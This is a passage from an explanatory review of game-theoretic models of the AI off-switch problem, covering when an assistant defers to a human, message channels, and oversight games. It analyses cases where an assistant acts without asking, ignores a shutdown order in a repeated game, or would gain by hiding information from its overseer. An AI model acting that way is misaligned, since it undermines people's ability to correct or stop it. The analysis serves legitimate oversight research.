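Garber and colleagues explain this by noting that better information can give the players more options for the set of cells in which the action happens. Each set they can achieve consists of whole columns plus one block. The file deletion variant has six cells, so there are 64 possible sets. If the user sees only the first digit, the players can achieve 14 of them, and the best is the bottom row. If she sees the full number, they can achieve 34. These include the original 14, because she can ignore the extra digit, so the best of the 34 is at least as good as the best of the 14.

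Here the best set is a new one, made up of the whole type A column and the lower two cells of the type B column. This set can come about only if the assistant acts on type A code and waits on type B code. In the bug-fixing game, being able to tell "some" from "many" raises the number of reachable sets from 14 to 46, and the new best set happens to require the assistant to wait more. The payoff is the value of the best set, so it can't fall as sets are added. But the amount of waiting depends on the best set's shape, which can be quite different once a new set becomes the best.

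The same picture shows that better information for the human can make the assistant wait less only if it makes her answers worse for some observation the assistant might have made, even though they are better overall. For a given observation, such as type A code, the values of acting and switching off don't change when she learns more about her own version. So if the assistant was willing to wait before and now strictly prefers not to, the value of waiting must have fallen. Type A meets this condition, since the value of waiting on it drops from 1 to 1/3.

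### How common the effects are

These two examples prove Propositions 4.9 and 4.11, each of which states that the effect occurs in at least one game. Garber and colleagues do not estimate how often it occurs, and they leave open whether their examples are "natural", in the sense of arising frequently in the real world.

Neither example depends on an exact tie. Each game has finitely many deterministic policy pairs, and the expected payoff of each pair changes smoothly with the payoffs and probabilities. In both examples the best pair is unique both before and after the change in information, so small changes to the numbers don't affect which pair is best, as the ranges for x and y illustrate. If someone filled in the payoff tables at random from a distribution that covers all values, each effect would occur with positive probability. But that probability might be small, and the payoffs in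 real decisions aren't drawn at random.

The bug-fixing pattern seems to be the more common of the two. It requires only that the assistant can't tell which cases it should ask about, and that going ahead is better on average across all of them. Many routine tasks with occasional exceptions fit that description. For example, an assistant tidying a shared folder might do well to delete old drafts without asking if it can't tell which ones somebody still needs. If it could identify the doubtful ones, it would have a reason to ask about those.

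The version-number pattern requires stricter conditions. What the human learns has to change her answer, and the new answer has to be right for some of the things the assistant might have seen and wrong enough for others that acting alone is the better choice. This could happen whenever a new display helps an overseer with the problems she usually faces but misleads her about a rarer kind that only the assistant can recognise. Researchers could measure how often it happens by changing what the overseer sees in a real approval system, then recording her error rate for each kind of request and how often the assistant asks.

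Such a test would also have to account for the propositions' assumption of optimal play. Garber and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm that fails to find an optimal policy may behave in ways their results don't capture. For example, an assistant that learned to ask about type A code when its user could see only the first digit might keep asking after she gets the full number, because nobody has retrained it.

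## Adding a message channel between human and assistant

In the file deletion game, the assistant runs legacy code without asking because its user can't tell which kind of code it has written. Garber and colleagues add messages to the game to see whether letting the assistant tell her fixes this. A large enough channel allows the assistant to wait every time, but a small one can make it wait much less than it would with no channel.

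### Cheap talk

The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they affect payoffs only through what the receiver does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a sender has private information and a receiver takes an action that affects both players' payoffs. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible observations into segments and reports only which segment contains the true one. The reports are more informative when the two players' interests are closer. In the off-switch game the players share a payoff, so only the number of available messages limits what they can report. An assistant whose interests differed from the human's would also have a reason to be vague.

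The only change to the game is that the players exchange messages after making their observations and before the assistant moves. Each player sends one message from a fixed set, and they send them simultaneously, so neither can reply to the other. The assistant then chooses between acting, waiting and switching itself off, knowing its own observation and the human's message. If it waits, the human decides, knowing her own observation and the assistant's message. In a one-bit channel, each player has two possible messages. If each has only one, neither can report anything, and the game is the same as the original.

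A request can reveal something even without a message, as it does in Tong's game, where asking lowers the payoff. The channel lets the assistant attach a label to each request. The labels have no built-in meaning, so the assistant can send any of them whatever the truth, such as "legacy" when the code is modern. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that this freedom separates cheap talk from verifiable evidence. The user can rely on the report only because a false one would lower the assistant's payoff along with hers.

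Garber and colleagues prove that adding messages never lowers the payoff of an optimal policy pair. This is Theorem 5.4 in the full version of their paper; it and the other results on messages are numbered one higher in the conference version. The proof is much shorter than the one for observations. If the assistant's set of messages grows from two to three, the players can leave the new message unused, so every policy pair they had before is still available. The best pair in the larger game therefore has at least as high a payoff as the best pair in the smaller one.

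The guarantee covers only the best pair of policies. Wolitzky points out that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. In the file deletion game, the assistant could send random messages and the user could ignore them. The assistant would run legacy code at once and ask about modern code. They would earn 7/4, the same as without a channel, and neither could do better by changing policy alone. To gain from the channel, they need a shared convention about what the messages mean.

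### One bit in the file deletion game

Suppose the assistant can send one bit, which it uses to tell the user whether the code is legacy or modern, and then waits in both cases. The user now knows both the code and her version, so she says yes exactly when they match. The program runs only in the two cases where it works, and the payoff rises from 7/4 to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Always waiting is now the assistant's only optimal policy, because only the user knows whether the code fits her version.

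If only the user can send a bit, she reports her version, and the assistant runs the program if it fits that version and switches itself off otherwise. The payoff is again 2, but this time the assistant never needs to ask.

Garber and colleagues generalise both cases in Corollary 5.6. They say that a player has unbounded communication if it has at least as many messages as possible observations, so that it can report what it saw in full. After such a report, the other player knows everything the sender knows, so the sender's observation is redundant and the earlier result about redundant observations applies. If the assistant has unbounded communication, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always waits. If the human does, there is one in which the assistant never waits.

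If both players can report in full, both pairs are optimal, and the common payoff gives no reason to prefer either. In the file deletion game, for example, the designer could have the assistant report the code to the user or have the user report the version to the assistant. Both designs earn 2, but the user makes every decision in the first and none in the second.

### How many messages the assistant needs

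An assistant that has read a large code base can't repeat all of it to its user, but she doesn't need a full report. Her response to a message is a yes or no for each observation she might have made. If two messages lead her to the same answers, the players can merge them without losing anything. Wolitzky gives a general version of this argument, in which each message states the response it produces.

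A user who has either version 1.0 or 2.0 can respond in only four ways: yes on both versions, on neither, on 1.0 only or on 2.0 only. So even if there were a hundred kinds of code, four messages would let the assistant always wait for her answer and still earn as much as if she knew everything it knows. Each message would amount to advice such as "say yes if you have version 2.0".

The human and the assistant would earn the same payoff with two messages as with four, provided that the assistant could also decide some cases alone. It would run any code worth running on both versions, switch itself off when the code was worth running on neither, and use its two messages for code that suits only one version. An assistant with four messages can ask about everything at no loss, but one with two may have to act without asking on some code to earn the same payoff, which gives it a reason not to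 wait.

### An extra message that makes the assistant ask less

Garber and colleagues prove that adding a message can make the assistant wait less often (Proposition 5.7). Their example has a tie as printed, and the table below corrects it by changing one entry.

The example can be read as a larger file deletion game. The user has one of four system versions, B1 to B4, all equally likely, and the assistant has written one of three kinds of code. Kinds A1 and A2 each have probability p, which is less than one half, and A3 has the remaining probability, 1 − 2p. The version and the kind of code are independent. Running the code is worth:

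| User's version | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5/p | −10/p | −1/(1 − 2p) |
| B2 | −10/p | 5/p | −1/(1 − 2p) |
| B3 | −10/p | −10/p | 1.5/(1 − 2p) (corrected) |
| B4 | 10/p | 10/p | 10/(1 − 2p) |

Multiplying each entry by the probability of its column removes p from the table:

| User's version | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
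| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Column total** | −5 | −5 | 9.5 |

The expected payoff of a policy pair is one quarter of the sum of the payoffs in the cells where the code runs. If the assistant must decide alone, it should run A3 and switch itself off on A1 and A2. The next table compares the relevant policies when it can also ask the human. A channel with only one possible message is equivalent to no channel.

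| Messages | Assistant's policy | User says yes on | Sum of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits on all three | B4 | 30 |
| 1 | Waits on A1 and A2, runs A3 | B4 | 20 + 9.5 = 29.5 |
| 2 | Waits on A1 and A2 with a message for each, runs A3 | B1 and B4 for A1; B2 and B4 for A2 | 15 + 15 + 9.5 = 39.5 |
| 2 | Waits on all three, with A2 and A3 sharing a message | B1 and B4 for A1; B2 and B4 for the shared message | 15 + 24 = 39 |
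| 3 | Waits on all three with a message for each | As above for A1 and A2; B3 and B4 for A3 | 15 + 15 + 11.5 = 41.5 |

Without a channel, the assistant always waits, because every other policy yields at most 24.5. With two messages, it does best to run A3 without asking. The sum is still 39 if A1 and A3 share a message instead of A2 and A3, and every other policy yields 31.5 or less. The assistant now waits with probability 2p, which can be as close to zero as one likes. With a third message, it always waits again. The expected payoff rises from 7.5 without a channel to 9.875 with two messages and 10.375 with three.

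The extra message makes the assistant ask less often because it changes the user's answers. Without the channel, she can't tell A1 from A2, so she says yes only on B4. This cautious rule works fairly well for A3. Asking about A3 gives up a gain of 1.5 on B3, but running it without asking would lose 2 in total, 1 each on B1 and B2.

Once she can tell A1 from A2, she also approves A1 on B1 and A2 on B2. If A3 shares a message with A2, she also approves A3 on B2 and loses 1 there, in addition to the missed 1.5. Asking about A3 now yields 2.5 less than perfect decisions would, while running it at once still yields 2 less. The extra version digit had a similar effect on type A code.

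The entry corrected here is printed as 1/(1 − 2p), which makes the total for A3 9 rather than 9.5, so the two policies in the table for two messages tie at 39. The assistant could then always wait at no loss, and the example would not show that it has to wait less. The example works as intended with any numerator strictly between 1 and 2. Below 1, the assistant would do better to let two kinds of code share a message and always wait. Above 2, it would run A3 without asking even if it had no channel. The proposition is therefore correct, and the effect doesn't depend on one exact number.

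Although the probability of asking drops to 2p, the assistant still asks in every case where a mistake would cause a large loss. If p is 0.01, it asks in only 2% of cases, but wrongly running the code in those cases loses 1,000, compared with about 1 in the other 98%. The example depends on this imbalance because the payoffs for A1 and A2 have to grow as their probability shrinks.

Garber and colleagues state that such an example exists for any starting number of messages, but the one they work through covers only the step from one message to two. Adding rare kinds of code, with stakes so high that each needs its own message, can extend it to larger numbers. A1, A2 and A3 then share the remaining messages as before.

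### Taking away the human's message

Proposition 5.8 states that restricting what the human can tell the assistant does not always make the assistant wait more. One might expect it to, because the more she can tell it, the better it can decide alone, and if she can tell it everything, it never needs to wait.

In the example that proves it, the human sees a number from 1 to 4 and the assistant sees one of five letters. All 20 combinations are equally likely. The action is worth:

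| Assistant sees | Human sees 1 | Human sees 2 | Human sees 3 | Human sees 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +10 | −30 | +10 | −30 |
| A | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
| B | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| C | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| D | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

Suppose first that neither player can send messages. The positive entries add up to 26, so a policy pair that takes the action in any −30 cell has a negative payoff. A pair that misses one of the +10 cells can earn at most 16/20 = 0.8. To do better, the players have to act in both +10 cells and in no −30 cell, which requires the assistant to wait on X and the human to say yes on 1 and 3 only. Every other letter has a −30 under 1 or 3, so on those letters both waiting and acting without waiting would lead to the action being taken in a −30 cell. The assistant therefore switches itself off on them. The payoff is 20/20 = 1, and the assistant waits in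 one fifth of cases.

Now let the human send one bit. She reports whether her number is in the left half of the table (1 or 2) or in the right half (3 or 4), and she gives the same answers to requests as before. In effect, the players now have a separate two-column game for each half, and they can play both perfectly:

| Assistant sees | Human reports 1 or 2 | Human reports 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
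| X | Wait | Wait |
| A | Act | Switch off |
| B | Wait | Switch off |
| C | Switch off | Act |
| D | Switch off | Wait |

The action now happens in exactly the eight cells where it helps, so the payoff is 26/20 = 1.3. The assistant waits in two fifths of cases. Without the bit, the payoff falls to 1 and the assistant waits half as often.

No other use of the bit does as well. Suppose the human sent the same message on 1 and 3. With letter A, perfect play requires the action to happen on 1 but not on 3, and with letter C, on 3 but not on 1. The assistant couldn't tell 1 from 3, so it would have to wait on both letters. On 1, the human would then need to say yes to A and no to C, but she can't tell the letters apart. The same problem arises if she sends one message on 1 and 4, on 2 and 3, or on 2 and 4. The only split that avoids it puts 1 with 2 and 3 with 4.

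With two bits, the human could report her number exactly. The payoff would stay at 1.3, and the assistant would never need to wait. The share of cases in which the assistant has to wait is therefore 0.2 with no channel, 0.4 with one bit from the human, and 0 with two. A single bit from the assistant would be less useful than one from the human. Each of the five letters calls for a different set of answers, and two messages can't distinguish all five, so the best payoff would be 1.1.

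The number of requests alone is a poor measure of how much control the human has, because the assistant waits less in both this example and the last one, but with different effects. An assistant with a second message of its own stops asking about A3 and runs it, so the human loses the chance to stop it. When the human loses her bit, the assistant drops both the proposals it used to ask about and those it used to carry out alone. It acts without asking in one fifth of cases when she has the bit, and never when she doesn't. This change makes the assistant less useful, but it wouldn't concern someone worried about an assistant that avoids its off switch.

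### When only the human has something to report

Messages also appear in a separate group of models, in which the human tells the assistant about her preferences and the assistant has no private knowledge of the world. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the message is a list of choices. In the paper's example, the human wants a good risotto, and she reports that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on. The assistant uses the list to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep her usual one or let her choose. A standard signalling game ends with the receiver's action, but in this one the human moves again if the assistant defers to her.

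Her judgement may be imperfect. Before she compares two options, a random error with standard deviation σ shifts the value she puts on each. Let m be the assistant's estimate, after reading the message, of how much better the new recipe is, and let s be the standard deviation of that estimate. Making the new recipe is then worth m and keeping the old one is worth 0. The paper's formula for the value of deferring simplifies to

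m·Φ(m/t) + (s²/t)·φ(m/t), where t = √(s² + 2σ²)

and Φ and φ are the distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution.

If the human makes no errors and the assistant is uncertain, deferring is always best, as in the original game. If she makes errors and the assistant is certain, s is zero and the value of deferring reduces to m·Φ(m/t). This is less than m when m is positive and less than 0 when m is negative, so the assistant should never defer. If she makes errors and the assistant is uncertain, the best choice depends on m, s and σ. Suppose m is 1, so that making the new recipe at once is worth 1. If s is 1 and she makes no errors, deferring is worth about 1.08. If σ rises to 1, deferring is worth only 0.91, and the assistant should go ahead. But if s then rises to 2, deferring is worth 1.26.

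Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and a message of 30 error-prone choices. They compared four ways for the assistant to compute its estimate. The assistant never deferred when it kept only a single best guess, which they treat as equivalent to using an ordinary neural network. It deferred in some cases with each of the three methods that tracked uncertainty, and those methods differed little from one another.

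They find that the human has no reason to lie, because the assistant uses whatever she reports to raise her payoff. They allow for an exception in a single round when her judgement contains random errors, and leave repeated play to later work.

An honest human may still be unable to say what she means if the channel has no message for it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) discusses the common practice of training language models on people's choices between two answers. The person has to pick one even if she can't compare them, so she may pick at random and reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again. This looks like error to the assistant, which then has less reason to defer to her. Letting her report that she can't compare the answers would remove this false sign of unreliability.

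In these models, if the human makes no errors, a more informative message from her can only reduce the assistant's expected gain from waiting. That gain is E[max(d, 0)] − E[max(m, 0)], where d is the true difference in value between the new option and the old one, and m is the assistant's expectation of d after her message. The first term doesn't depend on her message, and the second can only grow as the message becomes more informative. The gain never falls below zero, so always waiting remains optimal. In the game with numbers and letters, by contrast, a one-bit message from the human made the assistant wait twice as often.

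The difference arises because the assistant in the signalling models knows nothing that the human doesn't. Benavoli and colleagues illustrate their framework with a retailer deciding whether to refund a customer who says a product is defective. The right decision depends on whether the product is faulty and whether the customer is telling the truth. The human's ranking of the options already reflects her beliefs about these facts, and the assistant's task is to learn that ranking. If the assistant had noticed the same fault in a dozen other orders that morning, her ranking might be wrong, but in the model the assistant has no way to tell her and no reason to overrule her.

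## When the human ignores what a request reveals

To play her part in an optimal policy pair, the human has to know which observations lead the assistant to wait, and work out from each request what the assistant may have seen. Garber and colleagues also study a human who instead decides from her own observation alone, because the best policy pair can be very hard to find and people often reason only a step or two ahead about what others will do.

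### Finding the best policy pair

Checking whether a proposed policy pair in an off-switch game earns at least some amount k takes only one pass through the table of observations, but finding such a pair can be very slow. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method solves every such problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

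Their proof shows that a fast method for off-switch games would also solve the maximum-cut problem, another NP-complete problem, in which the task is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A network of n points becomes an off-switch game in which the human and the assistant each see one point, chosen independently and uniformly at random. The action is worth n² if a link joins their two points, −n⁴ if they see the same point, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is so large that a pair of policies loses overall if the assistant ever acts without asking, or if it waits on a point where the human would say yes. In any pair that avoids this loss, the points where the assistant waits and the points where the human says yes form two separate groups, and the expected payoff equals the number of links between them. Any leftover point can join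 either group without reducing that number. In a triangle, for example, the human might say yes on one corner while the assistant waits on the other two. This earns 2, the most links that any split of a triangle can cut.

The result is about the worst case, and games with few observations are easy to solve. The assistant's best reply to any one human policy is quick to find, so a designer can try each of the human's policies in turn. The human has four policies in the file deletion game, but with 30 possible observations she would have more than a billion. Following the best pair of policies is also much easier than finding it. If a designer found the pair and told the human the assistant's policy, she could work out her own answers with Bayes' rule.

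### How far people reason about others

Even in small games, people often reason less about each other than optimal play requires. Economists describe this reasoning in levels, where a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and each higher level replies to the levels below it. In one experiment, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random choices, with an average of 50, picks 33. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22. If everyone kept reasoning this way indefinitely, they would all pick 0, but the group average is typically between 20 and 35. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) found that an average of between one and two steps of thinking explains the results of nearly 100 games.

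Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, found that most of their subjects understood the games and tried to maximise their payoffs, but many had too simple a model of what others would do. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 decisions across 2,416 two-player games. They scored each theory on a scale from 0% for random predictions to 100% for a neural network trained on the decisions. Equilibrium play scored 24%, while a level-1 model with some noise and risk aversion scored 82%.

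In the off-switch game, a level-1 human would treat the assistant's moves as random. If the assistant made a request, she would learn nothing from it about what the assistant had seen, so she would go by her own observation.

This evidence is indirect, because the games above have no private information. They test whether people can predict what others will do, not whether they can infer what others know. Auctions come closer to testing that inference. When an object is worth the same to every bidder but each has only a private estimate of its value, the winner tends to be someone whose estimate was too high. Bidders often fail to allow for this and pay too much. The economists Eyster and Rabin modelled the mistake in 2005 as "cursed equilibrium", in which players predict how others will act on average but neglect how those actions depend on private information. *Cursed Rationalizability*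 (2026) treats it as a pure error of inference and cites an experiment in which people bid against computers that copied their own past bids. The results count against the idea that bidders pay too much simply because they have false beliefs about how others behave. In the off-switch game, a human who made this error in full, ignoring everything the AI's request reveals, would give the same answers as a level-1 human.

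However, the overseer's task is probably easier than that of a bidder in a sealed-bid auction, because she sees the request before she decides, while the bidder has to imagine winning. Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking*, point to experiments in which people bid more rationally in ascending auctions, where they can watch the other bids. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) models this difference with players who neglect what hypothetical events imply but learn from actions they observe.

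Experience also seems to help. In the number-picking game, the average moves close to 0 when the same group plays repeatedly. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) classed a substantial fraction of their subjects as level-1 or level-2, and found that experience predicts higher-level reasoning. So the assumption that the human ignores what requests reveal fits a new user better than it fits someone who has overseen the same assistant for months.

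### The assistant-unaware human

Garber and colleagues call a human assistant-unaware if she follows this rule:

- say yes if E[u_a(S) − u_o(S) | O_H = o_H] > 0
- say no if E[u_a(S) − u_o(S) | O_H = o_H] < 0

If the expectation is exactly 0, she may give either answer. A human who reasoned from the request would also condition on the assistant having waited. The unaware human ignores this but otherwise makes the best use of what she has seen.

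The assistant can predict her answers, so it treats her as a fixed part of its environment. After each observation o_A, it compares the values of its three moves, measured from the payoff of switching off:

- acting: E[u_a − u_o | o_A]
- waiting: E[(u_a − u_o) · 1{she says yes} | o_A]
- switching off: 0

Here 1{she says yes} equals 1 when she would approve and 0 when she would refuse. The assistant's best response is the move with the highest value. Both policies take only polynomial time to compute, first hers row by row and then the assistant's column by column. (The algorithm in the paper's appendix has a small error: it picks acting whenever acting is better than waiting, even if switching off would be better still. Comparing all three moves fixes this.)

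In the original file deletion game, the pair loses nothing if the user ignores what a request reveals, because she would give the same answers as in the best policy pair anyway. But suppose that 70% of programs are legacy code. Running the program is then worth 0.6 on average on version 1.0 and 0.8 on version 2.0, so a user who ignores what requests reveal approves all of them. The assistant therefore gains nothing by asking, and the pair earns 0.7. If the user knew that the assistant asks only about modern code, she would refuse on version 1.0, and the pair would earn 1.45. This kind of loss occurs whenever the share of legacy code is strictly between 5/8 and 5/6. Tong finds a similar loss in the oversight game when requests carry a penalty, because the AI has no reason to make a request if the human doesn't treat it as a warning.

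### When better information for the human lowers the payoff

Giving the assistant more information still can't lower the payoff (Proposition 6.3a). The unaware human's answers depend only on what she sees, so they stay the same whatever the assistant learns. The assistant is therefore in effect a single decision-maker, so Blackwell's result applies. The same argument covers messages from her to the assistant, provided she chooses them by a fixed rule, because to the assistant they are extra observations. Messages from the assistant to her don't help, because she ignores them.

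More information for the human, by contrast, can make things worse (Proposition 6.3b). In the example that proves it, the state consists of a number from 1 to 3 and a letter, A or B. All six combinations are equally likely, the assistant sees the letter, and not acting is worth 0. The action is worth:

| Number | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

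Suppose first that the human sees only whether the number is 3. She says no if it is. Otherwise the action is worth 1/4 on average, so she says yes. With letter A, the assistant waits, and the action goes ahead on 1 and 2. With letter B, waiting would lead to a gain of 1 on one of those numbers and a loss of 3 on the other, so the assistant switches itself off. The expected payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

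Suppose she now sees the exact number. When it is 2, the action is worth −1/2 on average, so she says no, and she now says yes only when it is 1. The assistant's best response is to wait whichever letter it sees. The action then goes ahead only when the number is 1, and the expected payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

She refuses on 2 because the action would lose 3 under letter B. When she knew less, the assistant switched itself off in that case, so she never had to decide on it, and her less detailed rule allowed the action that gains 2. The assistant can't recover that gain now by acting without asking on letter A, because it would then also act on 3, where the action loses 4.

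A human who reasoned from requests would earn 1/2 in both cases. If she saw the exact number, the assistant could ask only on letter A, and she would know from the request that approving on 2 was safe. The payoff therefore drops only because the human in the example doesn't draw that conclusion. It still falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if the loss of 3 is replaced by any loss strictly between 2 and 4, so the example doesn't depend on a tie.

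After the change, the assistant also asks on both letters instead of one, even though the pair earns less. If it could choose what the unaware human sees, it would do better to hide the exact number from her. Garber and colleagues compare this incentive to the interference with observations studied by Emmons and colleagues.

### Why the assistant may still ask less

Garber and colleagues show that better information can reduce deference even when the human is unaware, meaning that she learns nothing from the assistant's requests (Proposition 6.4). In optimal play, the assistant sometimes avoids asking so that the human learns more from its remaining requests, but this can't be the only reason for the effect, since it also occurs with an unaware human. In both the version-number example and the bug-fixing example, the human's answers in the optimal pair are the ones she would give from her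 own observation alone. The assistant therefore has the same best response whether or not she reasons from its requests, and better information reduces its deference by the same amount.

The remaining cause also explains the results for optimal play. New information changes the sets of cells in which the action can happen, and the best available set may require less waiting. An unaware human's answers depend only on her observation, so for each column the assistant can make the action happen in every row, only in the rows where she says yes, or in none. If the assistant can tell "some" bugs from "many", it has three columns instead of two, and therefore 27 sets to choose from instead of 9.

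Giving the unaware human better information works differently, because she can't choose to ignore it. She changes her answers whenever her averages change sign, so the assistant may lose some of the sets it could choose before. In both the version-number example and the three-row example, the assistant has nine sets to choose from before and after she learns more, but only four are available both times. In the version-number example, the assistant gains a set better than any it had before, but in the three-row example it loses its best one, in which the action happens only on 1 and 2 with letter A.

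## Requests that cost something, in one round and over many

In Garber and colleagues' game, asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and play ends after one decision. Later models deduct from the payoff for each request and repeat the game, so the human can learn from past requests and from what happened when the assistant didn't ask.

### What a price does to the original result

In the original game, the assistant should ask for the human's decision only if the gain from waiting, Δ, is larger than the cost of asking, c. In the hotel example, asking gained Rob 8 when he was fairly unsure what Alice wanted and 0.5 when he was 90% sure. If each question cost 1, he would ask in the first case and book at once in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that Δ shrinks towards zero as a bell-shaped belief about the action's value narrows, so any positive cost stops a sufficiently confident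 assistant from asking. The same rule applies when there is private information, so in the file deletion game the assistant would keep asking about modern code until a request cost 2.5.

The burden of making requests adds up in long tasks. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out that people judge long, complicated plans badly, which gives an assistant more reason to disregard their refusals. Submitting small steps that are easy to judge makes people's answers more reliable, but the number of requests then grows in proportion to the length of the task. Because of this added burden, the best assistant will take some uncertain steps without asking.

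Repetition creates a separate problem, because shutdown now rules out future actions as well as the current one. In the essay's example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the assistant has two possible actions, one worth −1 per round and the other +1. It proposes the first. The human can only approve the proposal or order a shutdown, so she orders a shutdown, but in this version she can't force it. If the assistant obeys, both players get 0. If it skips the round and proposes the other action next, they can earn 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds. An assistant that shares her payoff therefore ignores the order.

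The fix is to give her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the assistant on. She will then order a shutdown only if nothing else is worth trying, so the assistant has no reason to disobey. The essay offers no equally simple fix for the cost of asking. It suggests that an assistant that sometimes acts without asking, but stops when told to, may be safe enough, and that researchers should treat willingness to accept correction as a matter of degree.

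### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) attaches a penalty to the human's attention as well as to the assistant's requests. At each step, a pretrained system that neither player can alter proposes an action. The assistant chooses whether to play (go ahead) or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
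|---|---|---|
| **Assistant plays** | Proposal goes ahead | Proposal goes ahead |
| **Assistant asks** | Proposal goes ahead | Human can replace or stop it |

The choices are simultaneous because people can't watch every decision of a system that works largely on its own, so in effect they decide in advance when to watch. A request has no effect if the human isn't watching.

The main theorem concerns an assistant that switches from asking to playing in one state while the human's policy stays the same. If the switch doesn't lower the assistant's own value, it can't lower the human's either. This requires two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, which means that a single function Φ of both policies tracks both players' incentives: whenever one player changes policy alone, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. The two values can then be written as

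V_A = Φ + U_A(human's policy)

V_H = Φ + U_H(assistant's policy)

The other condition, the "ask-burden assumption", is that U_H doesn't fall when the assistant switches from asking to playing, so requests bring the human no separate benefit. The proof starts from the human's policy being fixed, which leaves U_A unchanged. A switch that doesn't lower V_A therefore can't lower Φ. By assumption it doesn't lower U_H either, so it can't lower V_H.

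If the players share a payoff, both conditions hold automatically, but the theorem is nearly trivial because the two values are the same number. The theorem also holds the human's policy fixed. If she ignores requests, an assistant that stops making them saves both players the cost, and she loses nothing, as the theorem implies. The theorem doesn't rule out that both would be much better off if the assistant asked and she listened.

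Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker guarantee for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward in each round is within κ of a shared one, the switch can lower the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. They test this in a small grid world with patches of lava, where overseeing reduces the human's reward by ten times as much as asking reduces the assistant's. With their values of κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, four times the penalty for stepping in lava, so it rules out very little. The players still learned to avoid the lava completely. The assistant asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, so at least a fifth of the requests had no effect.

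### Two language models learn when to pay attention

Their main experiment uses 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which an AI system uses tools such as email or payment services. In these tasks, a vague instruction can lead to harm. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a graph of about ten steps, typically including two risky ones. One version of Qwen3-30B played the assistant and another played the human. The two versions shared their underlying weights, but each had its own small set of trainable weights. At every step, each version received a description of the situation and output one word.

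In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to her smart lock from 8 PM. She doesn't make clear which emails count as invitations or when the access should end. Without oversight, those two steps go wrong with probabilities 0.8 and 0.75, at a penalty of 40 each. Finishing the task is worth 30, and each act of asking or overseeing costs 3. Never asking earns 30 − 32 − 30 = −32 on average, and asking and overseeing at every step earns about −18. Doing so only at the two risky steps earns about 11 or 12. (The paper gives 21, but it doesn't charge the full cost of asking and overseeing that it charges when the assistant always asks.)

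Overman and Bayati trained the two models on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30, in ten separate runs. Each model learned from the shared reward alone, without messages to the other. The results were:

| | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% |
| Human player oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Assistant asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
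| Human player oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |
| Average reward on test scenarios | about −20 | +8.4 |

The experiment shows that two models can learn to be attentive at the same moments, even on tasks they haven't seen. It doesn't test the problem of private information, because both models read the same description. At the second risky step in the lock scenario, that description states that the user gave no end time, so the human player can spot the danger without learning anything from the request. By design, oversight also makes every risky step safe, so the human player's judgement is never tested. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to later work.

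### A hazard that only the robot can see

Tong keeps the choices between playing and asking and between trusting and overseeing, but gives each player private information. Only the human knows her values, and only the assistant knows whether its proposal is harmful. Everything else, including the two costs and the shared payoff, is common knowledge.

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf with a fast, long-reach grasp. Its sensors can detect whether a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The operator on the floor can't check this, but she will see the outcome.

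| Outcome | Probability if the rack is damaged | Probability if it is sound | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | 0.70 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Item drops | 0.20 | 0 | −700 |
| Normal retrieval, instability later | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Retrieval 30% faster, no incident | 0 | 0.80 | +500 |
| Faster, with slight misalignment | 0 | 0.15 | +200 |

The retrieval has an expected value of −840 if the rack is damaged and +430 if it is sound. Both players initially assign probability 0.30 to the rack being damaged. The robot is also uncertain about the operator's values. It assigns probability 0.5 to the values in the table and 0.5 to values under which she would not want to stop the retrieval even if the rack were damaged. A request costs 100, and overseeing costs nothing.

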